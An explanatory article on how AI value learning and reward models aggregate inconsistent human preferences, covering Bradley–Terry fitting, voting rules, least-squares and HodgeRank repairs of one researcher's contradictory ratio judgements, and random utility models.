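# How to aggregate inconsistent preferences when an AI system learns the value of outcomes

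## What makes valuations inconsistent, and why does an AI system have to resolve them?

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. An outcome is anything people can value, such as a state of the world, a state of health, a research project or a language model's answer to a question. Judgements about outcomes often contradict each other, either because two people disagree or because one person's answer on Friday does not fit the answer she gave on Monday. An aggregation rule turns many judgements into one ranking, score or choice, and two rules can put different outcomes first when given the same judgements.

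An early paper on the task, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), describes a hypothetical system that models the world, rates the outcomes it can reach, and takes the action leading to the best-rated one. Labelled examples from people are used to adjust the ratings. Soares preferred learning the goal to writing it by hand because hand-written goals leave things out. For example, the goal "cure cancer" doesn't rule out kidnapping people to experiment on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) defines a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. All of a person's pairs together form a function V. The system estimates V and tries to maximize the estimated value.

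The best-known working version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train language models. Human annotators pick the better answer from each pair. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a function that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

Giving each outcome a single score puts the outcomes in a single ranking, so if X scores higher than Y and Y scores higher than Z, X must score higher than Z. People's preferences don't always have this property, which is called transitivity. The data may contain a cycle in which X is preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Scores that matched all three judgements would have to make X's score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states the general result that a reward model can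 represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Developers who train on a score therefore resolve the contradictions in their data, whether or not they mean to, because the fitted scores must contradict at least one preference in every cycle.

How an AI system resolves inconsistent preferences matters more than the size of the score differences might suggest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when developers strongly optimize a language model for high scores, even a small difference between two answers' scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other. Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without scores. The system still has to produce an answer, so its developers settle the contradictions at a different point in the process.

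### What people are asked, and what a model makes of it

Developers usually ask people which of two options is better, a judgement called a pairwise comparison. Sometimes they ask for a little more detail, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where participants chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

A more demanding question is how many times better one outcome is than the other. Sempere (2022) used this question in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and gave answers like "10 times as valuable" or "0.01 times as valuable".

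The remaining common form is the rating, where an annotator sees one outcome and gives it a number, say from 0 to 100. Rating 15 outcomes takes only 15 judgments, whereas comparing every pair would take 105. However, each annotator has to decide privately what a 70 means.

The form of the question also determines which contradictions can appear. One round of ratings cannot contain a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order. Sempere's app could not record one either, because its sorting procedure skips the comparison that would complete the cycle. A dataset may therefore lack cycles because of how the questions were asked. Different forms of question can also produce conflicting answers. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people will choose one option over another in a direct comparison and then rate the rejected option higher.

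To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the chance that people prefer X to Y to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(X) and r(Y):

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

If two outcomes have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An outcome that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

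The model allows some inconsistency. If X scores one point higher than Y, it predicts that people will pick Y about a quarter of the time, so a few stray answers don't contradict it. But it also requires odds to multiply, which they may not do in real data. If people favour X over Y by 3 to 1 and Y over Z by 2 to 1, the model requires them to favour X over Z by 6 to 1.

The formula also can't distinguish one person's wavering from disagreement between people. Suppose B wins 60% of its comparisons with A. One person might pick B six times out of ten, or 60% of a population might firmly prefer B while 40% firmly prefer A. The fitted gap is about 0.4 points in both cases. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), RLHF methods assume that human preferences reflect a single true reward function up to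 noise, which is equivalent to assuming one wavering person.

### One person against herself

In Sempere's study, one researcher judged item M twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These ratios imply that M is 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Both ratios rank M above J, so asking only which item was better would have missed the inconsistency. Another participant took particular care to be consistent, yet for one pair of items his answers implied a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. The researchers spent only an hour or two each on the exercise, and Sempere thinks more time would have helped.

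Cycles within one person's preferences seem to be fairly uncommon. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* reports a survey in which participants compared statements about their motives in pairs. Of 2,223 sets of three comparisons, 178 (8%) broke transitivity, and all of these came from about a third of the participants. When the same people ordered ages, heights and weights, 2.6% of the sets broke transitivity. Those quantities have a definite order, so some of the 8% must also be mistakes, but the rest needs another explanation. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce, and gives mixed motives within one test as a possible cause.

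Mixed motives can produce a cycle of preferences even when a person makes no mistakes. In the experiment in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, students chose between alternatives that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the days of migraine per week. The experimenters set the values so that anyone who picks whichever alternative wins on more attributes will have preferences that form a cycle. That is an understandable way to choose between complicated alternatives.

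People seem to change their answer to a repeated question much more often than their preferences form a cycle. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which close comparisons are more likely to flip, although 75 comparisons is a small sample.

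One person's ratings of the same thing can also vary, sometimes widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting, as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Annotators also rated the harmfulness of pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In about 29% of 281 cases, the same annotator's two scores were more than 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm score in one wording and zero in another.

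Replacing people with AI judges does not remove the inconsistency. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates are dated.

### People against each other

Even if each person were perfectly consistent, the data would still conflict because people disagree. Sempere's six researchers ranked the 15 items in broadly similar orders but differed greatly on how much more valuable one item was than another. One researcher judged the most valuable item to be worth about 10^5 times the least valuable, while another put the factor at more than 10^12. People agree more often than not on ordinary chatbot answers. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 prompts. Part of the remaining disagreement will arise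 because individual annotators do not always give the same answer when asked the same question again. Another part arises because annotators understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Now strip all of that out. Take five people who understand the question in the same way, never waver and never cycle. Two of them rank A over C over B. The other three rank B over A over C. The example comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, where the outcomes are colours (A is red, B is blue, C is green). Each person's ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, so there are 15 in all:

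| Outcome | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

An outcome's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, so it comes first. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. This makes B the Condorcet winner, an outcome that a majority prefers to each other candidate, taken one at a time.

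There is a case for each answer. B is the favourite of three of the five people and would win a vote against A alone. But B is also the last choice of the other two, while A is nobody's last choice. A has the higher Borda score because all five people prefer it to C, while only three prefer B to C. It is debatable whether comparisons with C should affect the choice between A and B. The question matters in practice because, under ideal conditions, a standard reward model ranks outcomes by their Borda scores.

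The majority preferences in this example happen to be consistent, with B preferred to A, A to C and B to C. But majority preferences can be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three people have the rankings X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, majorities of two to one prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so there is no Condorcet winner. Nobody holds the circular preference individually, and asking each person to think harder would not remove it.

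### What the data reveal, and whose judgement should count

Inconsistent valuations raise two questions that are easily confused, one statistical and one normative. The statistical question is what the data reveal about people's preferences, such as whether a 3-to-2 split would survive a repeat, or whether 400 or 33 is closer to what the researcher thinks. More data and better models help answer it. The normative question is whose judgement should count, or which of one person's judgements should. In the five-person example, everybody's ranking is known and fixed, so the statistical question is fully answered, but the choice between A and B is still open. Considering more voting rules only adds to the choice, because the rules can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 voters' rankings of three options for which three well-known voting methods each put a different option first.

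Builders of reward models often treat inconsistency as a statistical problem. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for cycles in the annotations and corrects or down-weights the comparisons that conflict with a trusted reference model. This makes sense when a cycle comes from near-ties between similar answers. But the paper also lists conflicting preferences between groups of annotators as a cause of cycles, and correcting those cycles means siding with one group.

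Cleaning the data can unintentionally have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses are preferences before working out how to combine them, and the greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 is a good example of why. But when they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their harm data, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the requests, because the less consistent annotators also tended to see less harm. Dropping these annotators may well be right, but it is also a decision to exclude the more permissive people.

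The normative question takes another form within one person. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a smart pantry whose owner eats Doritos whenever they are there, though he would rather eat something healthier. His behaviour and his considered view are both real evidence about him, but they support different shopping lists. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar case, a smoker who would not want to smoke if she knew what it did to her health. A score for "smoking" alone would not record the false belief behind her preference.

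The right answer depends partly on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. In the first, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. A dissenting annotator has then made a mistake, and the designers can overrule her. In the second, annotators supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, better-informed annotators deserve more weight. If it concerns what the community thinks, the 3 to 2 split is itself the finding, and developers should not treat the majority's answer as the community's. In the third, annotators have authority as a representative sample of the public, and their decision gives developers a reason to comply even if they disagree. Majority rule is then a natural starting point and would favour B, but Coyne adds that it needs a moral argument behind it and that some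 philosophers doubt there is a good one. Asking the five people more questions about A, B and C would not settle which role they have.

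## How can one person's contradictory ratings be turned into a ranking?

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, one researcher's answers implied a value of either 400 or 33 for the same ratio, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it. A value-learning system needs a single number, and there are several standard ways to produce one. They all give the same result when the answers are consistent, but when the answers conflict, the choice of method can determine which outcome ranks first.

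Sempere wanted to turn the six researchers' answers into a unit of research value. Forecasters could then have estimated how much the group would value a new project, and funders could have acted on the estimate. The plan required reasonably consistent answers, which he expected to get.

Sempere's *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* describes the web app the researchers used. The app sorts the items as the researcher compares them, using merge sort, which puts short lists in order and then merges them into longer ones. The researcher is never asked to compare two items whose order follows from earlier answers, so the data contain no cycles. With 15 items, a researcher compares at most 45 of the 105 possible pairs.

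The six participants ordered the works somewhat differently, but they disagreed much more about the sizes of the differences in value. Linch Zhang thought a post he had written was pretty valuable, while Misha Yagudin thought it was worth very little. Zhang may not have been favoring his own work, since he was one of the harsher judges of his other piece on the list. The gap between a participant's top and bottom items averaged 7.6 orders of magnitude (powers of ten), ranging from 5.1 for Fin Moorhouse to 12.6 for Gavin Leech. Leech took particular care over consistency, so carelessness probably doesn't explain his wide range. The vague question may explain it better, since some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. Sempere decided that next time he would tell people whether to count a work's total value or only the difference it made.

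### Four answers and an extra item

Yagudin's ratings of M contradict each other. In three steps, he rated K at 2 times the value of J, L at 100 times K, and M at 2 times L, which makes M worth 400 times J. But when he compared M with J directly, he rated it at only 33 times J. If these were his only four answers and J is worth 1, what is M worth?

The direct answer gives 33, and the chain of three steps gives 400. One compromise is their geometric mean, √(33 × 400) ≈ 115. The geometric mean suits ratios better than the ordinary average because it treats "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" as errors of the same size.

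The other common compromise is least squares on logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 10, the three steps in the chain are 0.30, 2.00 and 0.30, which add up to 2.60, while the direct answer is 1.52. The four answers must move by a total of 1.08 to agree, and least squares minimizes the sum of the squared movements. Moving one answer by the full 1.08 gives a sum of 1.08² ≈ 1.17. Moving each of the four by 0.27 gives 4 × 0.27² ≈ 0.29, the smallest possible sum. So each step in the chain falls by 0.27 and the direct answer rises by 0.27, to 1.79. This makes M worth 10^1.79, or about 62. The steps shrink from 2, 100 and 2 to roughly 1.07, 54 and 1.07, which multiply to the same figure.

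If we added an invented item, Q, and Yagudin said only that it was worth 80 times J, every method would value Q at 80 because nothing would contradict that answer.

| Method | Value of M | Value of Q | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer only | 33 | 80 | Q |
| Least squares on logarithms | 62 | 80 | Q |
| Geometric mean of the two routes | 115 | 80 | M |
| Chain only | 400 | 80 | M |

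The two compromises are both reasonable, and they disagree about whether M or Q is better.

A purely ordinal method, which uses only the winner of each comparison, has no contradictions to resolve here, because the ranking M > L > K > J fits all four of Yagudin's answers. But it can't determine where Q ranks. Yagudin said only that Q beats J, so Q could go anywhere above J, and four different rankings fit equally well.

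Sempere fixed one item's value at 1 as a reference and valued each other item at the geometric mean of the routes between it and the reference, using only routes along which value rises at every step or falls at every step. In his example, three routes make B worth 60, 20 and 25 times as much as A, so B's value is about 31 times A's. This method can change the order implied by Yagudin's four answers. With J as the reference, L has only one usable route, through K, and keeps its value of 200, while M has two routes and averages 115. L therefore ranks above M, although Yagudin said M was twice as valuable as L. Using M as the reference puts M back above L but puts K below J. Least squares gives the same ratios whichever item is the reference, and here it preserves Yagudin's whole order, with K at 1.07, L at 57 and M at 62. The study used a different reference item and had more of Yagudin's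 answers, so its published values need not have this flaw.

Methods that take logarithms of values work only if those values are positive. Sempere's app assumes that all research does at least some good. That may be reasonable for a list of respected papers, but a system that has to value states of the world will need to give some of them negative values.

### Why least squares favours the direct answer

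On the logarithmic scale, 62 is three times as close to 33 as it is to 400. A theorem in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (Bozóki and Tsyganok, 2017) explains why. A spanning tree is a set of comparisons just large enough to link all the items. It has no loops, so it can't contain a contradiction, and it gives every item a definite value. The least-squares value of each item is the geometric mean of its values across all the spanning trees in the data. Yagudin's four comparisons form a loop, so leaving out any one of them produces a spanning tree. Without the direct comparison, M is worth 400. Without any one of the other three, M is worth 33, because the direct comparison remains. The geometric mean of 33, 33, 33 and 400 is about 62.

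Going through every spanning tree is impractical for a long list, since fifteen items with all 105 comparisons have about 2 × 10^15 of them. Analysts instead solve a set of linear equations, one for each item. Each equation sets the item's logarithmic score equal to the average, over its comparisons, of the other item's score plus the stated log ratio. For example, M's score is the average of two sums, L's score plus 0.30 and J's score plus 1.52.

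A statistical argument leads to the same answer. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, an analysis of how to fit Sempere's data, treats each stated ratio as the true ratio multiplied by a random error, which makes the problem an ordinary linear regression on logarithms. If the errors are independent and equally large on average, the chain has three times the variance of the direct answer, because it contains three errors instead of one, and so deserves a third of the weight. That gives 33^(3/4) × 400^(1/4), or 62.

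By this reasoning, averaging the two routes equally would be right if comparing M directly with J were as error-prone as the three steps combined. That could be true, since people may find it hard to judge how many minor works add up to a major one. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, describe a method that compares items only with chosen reference items, which avoids distortions from comparing very important items with unimportant ones.

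If the analyst knows which answers are less reliable, least squares can take that into account. The model in *R&D evaluation methodology based on group-AHP with uncertainty* (2021) lets the spread of the errors depend on the judge's expertise. The analyst can do the same for one person's confidence in each answer by dividing each squared error by its variance, so that unreliable answers are adjusted more than reliable ones. Suppose Yagudin's error on the 100-fold step was typically twice as large as on the other answers. That step then has four times the variance and absorbs four sevenths of the discrepancy, which puts M at about 47. If the direct answer was the less reliable one instead, by the same factor, M comes out at about 137. Q, at 80, ranks above M in the first case and below it in the second. The ranking therefore depends on how confident he was in each answer, which the app didn't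 ask him.

The 62 for M is only a rough estimate. Three comparisons would have been enough to link four items, so the fourth comparison gives a rough idea of the size of Yagudin's errors. It implies that a typical answer is off by a factor of about 3.5. The standard error on M is then a factor of about 3 in either direction, from about 21 to about 180. This range includes Q's 80, so the data don't settle whether M or Q is better. If Yagudin had compared all 105 pairs of 15 items with errors of this size, the standard error on any one ratio would fall to a factor of about 1.6.

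That calculation assumes independent errors, though. A rater who remembers earlier answers and tries to match them, as Leech did, will produce more consistent numbers that aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Even Leech's answers included one pair with conflicting ratios of 10 and 50,000. Their geometric mean is about 700, which differs from each by a factor of roughly 70, so it is unclear whether it represents anyone's opinion. Sempere thought his exercise could be read as noise reduction or as "garbage in, garbage out". He would rather have people revise their own estimates until they are more consistent, then discuss them with each other, and only then combine the numbers. Users of the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular decision-making method built on ratio comparisons, have a similar rule of thumb that people should revise their answers if they are more than a tenth as inconsistent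 as random ones.

### Outliers, and orders that least squares overturns

When the errors are squared, one wild answer can distort the values of everything linked to it. The usual remedy is to minimize the sum of the absolute errors instead. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) discusses this variant, which handles outliers better but requires linear programming in place of simple equations. It doesn't help with Yagudin's four answers. They have to move by 1.08 in total, and every way of dividing that total among them gives the same sum of absolute errors, so any value of M from 33 to 400 is equally good. The method needs further comparisons that agree with each other before it can identify which answer is the outlier.

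Csató and Bozóki explain that least squares gives unique values, apart from the choice of unit, if and only if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. If a person compares films only with films and meals only with meals, no calculation can determine how much a film is worth in meals.

Even when the comparisons contain no cycle, so that some ranking respects them all, least squares can give a unique answer that contradicts one of them. Csató and Bozóki give an example with seven items and eleven comparisons, where the winner of each comparison is better by the same factor. Item 1 beats items 2, 6 and 7. Item 2 beats items 3 and 4, which beat others further down. Least squares puts item 2 slightly above item 1 because item 1 beat items 6 and 7, which come out near the bottom, by no more than the standard factor. A narrow win over a weak item counts against the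 winner. This makes sense if the factor is a real judgement of size. But if the person only said "better" and an analyst filled in "twice as good", the ranking contradicts a stated preference because of a number the person never gave. Choosing a smaller factor would not help, because the result doesn't depend on the factor.

The main rival to least squares is the eigenvector method, recommended by Thomas Saaty, who founded the Analytic Hierarchy Process. It gives each item a value proportional to a sum over its comparisons, in which each stated ratio is multiplied by the other item's value. According to *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026), it remains the most popular procedure, although the geometric mean, which is equivalent to least squares when every pair has been compared, has strong axiomatic support. Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada (2020), in *On the similarity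 between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method*, estimate how far apart the two methods' results can be for a given level of inconsistency. On Yagudin's four answers, both give 62. But the eigenvector method can also overrule the winner of a comparison when there is no cycle. In an eight-item example from Csató and Bozóki, it ranks item 2 above item 1, against the stated preference, when the factor is 3, but ranks them correctly when the factor is 4.

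One fix is to fill in the missing comparisons before computing any values, choosing them so that the most inconsistent set of three items is as consistent as possible, then the next most inconsistent, and so on. Csató and Bozóki report a proof that the resulting values never contradict a stated preference when the stated preferences are all equally strong and form no cycle. The method requires solving a series of linear programmes, which usually takes under a second for problems of practical size.

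### Small loops and large ones

No set of values can fit all of Yagudin's answers, so least squares always leaves a remainder. Jiang and colleagues call this remainder a "certificate of reliability" and argue that a ranking is incomplete without it. A small remainder means the ranking accounts for most of what people said, while a large one means there may be no sensible ranking to find.

HodgeRank divides the data into three parts, which Hodge theory calls the gradient, curl and harmonic components. The gradient component is the consistent part, made up of the differences between the fitted scores. The curl component consists of inconsistent cycles among three items, where all three pairs have comparisons. The harmonic component consists of inconsistencies around larger loops that don't show up in any such triangle. The squared sizes of the three components add up to the squared size of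 the whole, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so an analyst can state what share of the data each one accounts for.

Sempere's description of the app includes a triangle in which A is worth 2 times B, B is worth 10 times C, and A is worth 100 times C. Multiplying the first two answers makes A worth 20 times C, while the direct answer is 100. Least squares gives about 58. Yagudin's four answers form a loop with no triangles, because none of them compares L with J or M with K. His entire error therefore belongs to the larger-loop part, and each answer is off by the same 0.27 in the same direction around the loop.

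The two kinds of inconsistency can make different parts of a ranking unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the expensive group to anything in the cheap one. The inconsistencies here are mostly triangles among similar items, so the ranking is reliable for items far apart but not for neighbours. If larger loops dominate, the broad order is doubtful too.

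This reading needs care when few pairs have been compared. If Yagudin had also compared M with K, his loop would have split into two triangles, and the same contradiction would have counted as local. When every pair has been compared, the larger-loop part is always zero. An app that deliberately skips most pairs will therefore produce larger loops partly because it skipped them.

The size of the remainder can also mislead. In *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice*, Bloch and Olckers (2021) define the cycle ratio as the squared remainder divided by the squared total. The ratio is only about 0.05 for Yagudin's four answers, mainly because the answers are so large, but the order of M and Q still depends on the method.

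HodgeRank can leave a remainder even when the ratings don't contradict each other. Bloch and Olckers take three people, with i below j and j below k, and code every "higher" as 1 and every "lower" as −1. HodgeRank treats these numbers as sizes, so the two steps of 1 should add up to a gap of 2 between i and k. But that comparison is also coded as 1, which gives a cycle ratio of 1/9. Bloch and Olckers applied the method to 423 Indonesian hamlets, where nine households in each had ranked one another from poorest to richest. Most hamlets had a cycle ratio of around 0.15, some of which may come from this coding. Judged against a detailed survey of consumption, the method identified poor households about as well as a community meeting did. This is one of the few checks of such a ranking against something measurable, and no comparable survey exists for the value of research.

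Finding the scores takes computing time proportional to the cube of the number of items, so doubling the list makes it take eight times as long. Separating the triangles from the larger loops can take time proportional to the ninth power, in which case doubling the list makes it take 512 times as long. This step is much faster when the data are sparse.

### Reversing as few judgements as possible

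Another approach keeps most of the person's judgements unchanged and discards a few entirely. It represents each judgement as an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one, then looks for the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that this is equivalent to removing the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle, then listing all the rankings compatible with the rest.

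The method makes sense if a person makes few mistakes and each judgement is equally likely to be wrong. It needs only the winner of each comparison, and it ignores any numbers the person gave. Suppose someone says X is 10 times as good as Y, Y is 10 times as good as Z, and Z is 1.1 times as good as X. Reversing any one of the three judgements breaks the cycle, so three rankings tie, and each outcome comes first in one of them. Least squares ranks X over Y over Z, because overruling the 1.1 produces a much smaller error than overruling either of the tens. If all three judgements had the same strength, least squares would give the outcomes equal scores.

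Ties become common as the number of outcomes grows. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* went through every possible set of preferences on up to five outcomes, including sets with missing comparisons. The average number of rankings tied for best was 2.6 for three outcomes and 9.4 for five. Only about 10% of the five-outcome sets had a single best ranking. In a random sample of sets with seven outcomes, the average was about 36. Many of these ties come from missing comparisons, as with Q, rather than from cycles.

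Finding even one of the best rankings is also hard. Fifteen items have about 1.3 trillion orderings. A search algorithm can avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every long list. HodgeRank can be computed quickly even for long lists.

The essay also compares how well the two methods preserve the consistent parts of a person's preferences. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, and a good repair should preserve the order of the fruits. Neither method guarantees this. Across all sets of five outcomes, the fewest-changes method kept consistent groups like the fruits intact about 97% of the time on average, and HodgeRank about 93%. No practical method can score perfectly, because some sets of preferences would need an exponentially growing number of rankings to preserve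 every consistent group at least once. If the outcomes divide into two groups and the person prefers everything in one to everything in the other, the fewest-changes method provably keeps everything in the preferred group ranked higher. For HodgeRank this is only a conjecture, though it held for every set of up to five outcomes and in random tests with up to 13.

For a group of people, the equivalent procedure is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that overrules the fewest of the group's pairwise judgements. Take the five people from the previous section, two with the ranking A–C–B and three with B–A–C. The ranking B–A–C overrules 4 of their 15 judgements, because the first two people prefer both A and C to B. The ranking A–B–C overrules 5, and every other ranking overrules at least 6, so the Kemeny rule puts B first. Jiang and colleagues show that when everyone has compared every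 pair, least squares fitted to the winner of each comparison gives the same order as the Borda score, which puts A first in this example.

The Kemeny rule also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is one correct ranking, and each judgement independently has the same chance, above one half, of agreeing with it. Then the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements, which is the one the Kemeny rule picks, is the most likely to be correct. Like the regression behind least squares, this justification assumes that contradictions are errors, and that assumption may be wrong.

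### Choices between gambles

An AI system rarely picks an outcome directly. It picks an action that may lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. A ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a sure L is better than an even chance of M or K. The ratios in Sempere's app don't show this either, because a ratio of 50 means being indifferent between one paper and 50 books of the lesser kind. Someone could accept that exchange and still refuse a fair-looking gamble on the paper.

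The standard theory of choice under risk, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities. If these preferences satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be given a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, also apply to plain outcomes. Continuity requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Independence requires that mixing a third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.

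The Allais paradox is a well-known violation of independence. In experiments, people tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m), but the second requires it to be smaller.

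None of the repairs above can fix this, because there is no cycle. The person's two choices involve four different lotteries, so the arrows representing them don't connect. Least squares fits both choices perfectly, and the fewest-changes method has nothing to change. The contradiction appears only when the lotteries are broken down into outcomes and probabilities.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* looks for a way to represent inconsistent preferences so that an algorithm could repair them, and finds none that works. One option is to draw arrows between outcomes, each with a number for the strength of the preference. HodgeRank can easily repair these, but an arrow between $1 million and $5 million can't record that the person's choice flips when the probabilities change. Recording every preference between lotteries would capture the flip, but even two outcomes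 make infinitely many lotteries, so the record may have no finite description, and the essay offers no algorithm for repairing it.

A developer with a finite list of someone's choices could still look for the utilities that contradict the fewest of them. In the Allais case, this means overruling one of the two choices, and the count is one whichever choice the developer overrules.

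## Are contradictory judgements noise, or do they express more than one value?

Least squares and the fewest-changes method both treat a contradiction as a mistake and find the ranking that needs the least correction. But people can contradict themselves because they care about more than one thing. A reviewer who judges projects by rigour on Monday and by usefulness on Friday may give conflicting answers without making an error on either day. Random errors and changing standards often leave different patterns in the data, so statistics can help to tell them apart, though not completely.

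### A fixed score plus a random error

The usual statistical account of noisy choice is the random utility model. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, write it as

U_i = λ_i + ε_i

where λ_i is the fixed score of option i and ε_i is a random error that averages zero. Whenever a person compares two options, each gets a fresh error, and she picks the one with the higher total. If the errors follow a bell curve, this is Thurstone's model, which dates from the 1920s. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on one side, the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

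Suppose each option's error is drawn independently from the same distribution. The difference between two errors is then as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher fixed score wins more than half the time. Therefore, if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X must usually beat Z.

The model also implies something stricter. The gap between X's score and Z's is the X–Y gap plus the Y–Z gap, so it is at least as large as either of them, and a larger gap means a better chance of winning. Statisticians call this pattern strong stochastic transitivity:

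If P(X over Y) ≥ ½ and P(Y over Z) ≥ ½, then P(X over Z) ≥ the larger of the two.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if X beats Y two thirds of the time and Y beats Z two thirds of the time, X beats Z at least two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, in which odds multiply, makes the stricter prediction that X beats Z exactly 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, so a violation counts against the whole family of models that differ only in that shape.

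It doesn't hold if the errors have different distributions. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual numbers on their sides:

| Die | Sides | Beats | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B | 2/3 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C | 2/3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D | 2/3 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A | 2/3 |

Each roll is a fixed average plus an independent error, but B never varies while the others vary a lot, which produces a cycle. Correlated errors can also break the pattern, and a person whose standards change makes correlated errors.

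### One person with three orderings

One person might rank X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y a third of the time each, depending on their mood. In an earlier example, three voters with these rankings produced a circular majority.

| Ordering at the time | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y–Z | yes | yes | yes |
| Y–Z–X | no | yes | no |
| Z–X–Y | yes | no | no |
| Share of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

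Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 2/3, but it is only 1/3. The person has a consistent ranking at every moment, yet no fixed scores with independent, identically distributed errors could produce her choices.

A person might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these judgements, all three options get the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. The model then predicts a 50% chance of choosing either option in every pair, as it would for someone who is indifferent between them, even though this person has a preference in every pair.

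Her choices fit a random utility model with correlated errors. Give each option 3 points when it is first in her ordering, 2 when it is second and 1 when it is third. Every option averages 2 points, with an error of +1, 0 or −1. The errors are correlated because when X is one point above its average, Y is always at its average and Z is one point below. The same data can therefore be described as three orderings or as one score per option with correlated errors. We can't tell from the percentages whether a shift in X's score was a lapse of attention or a change of standard.

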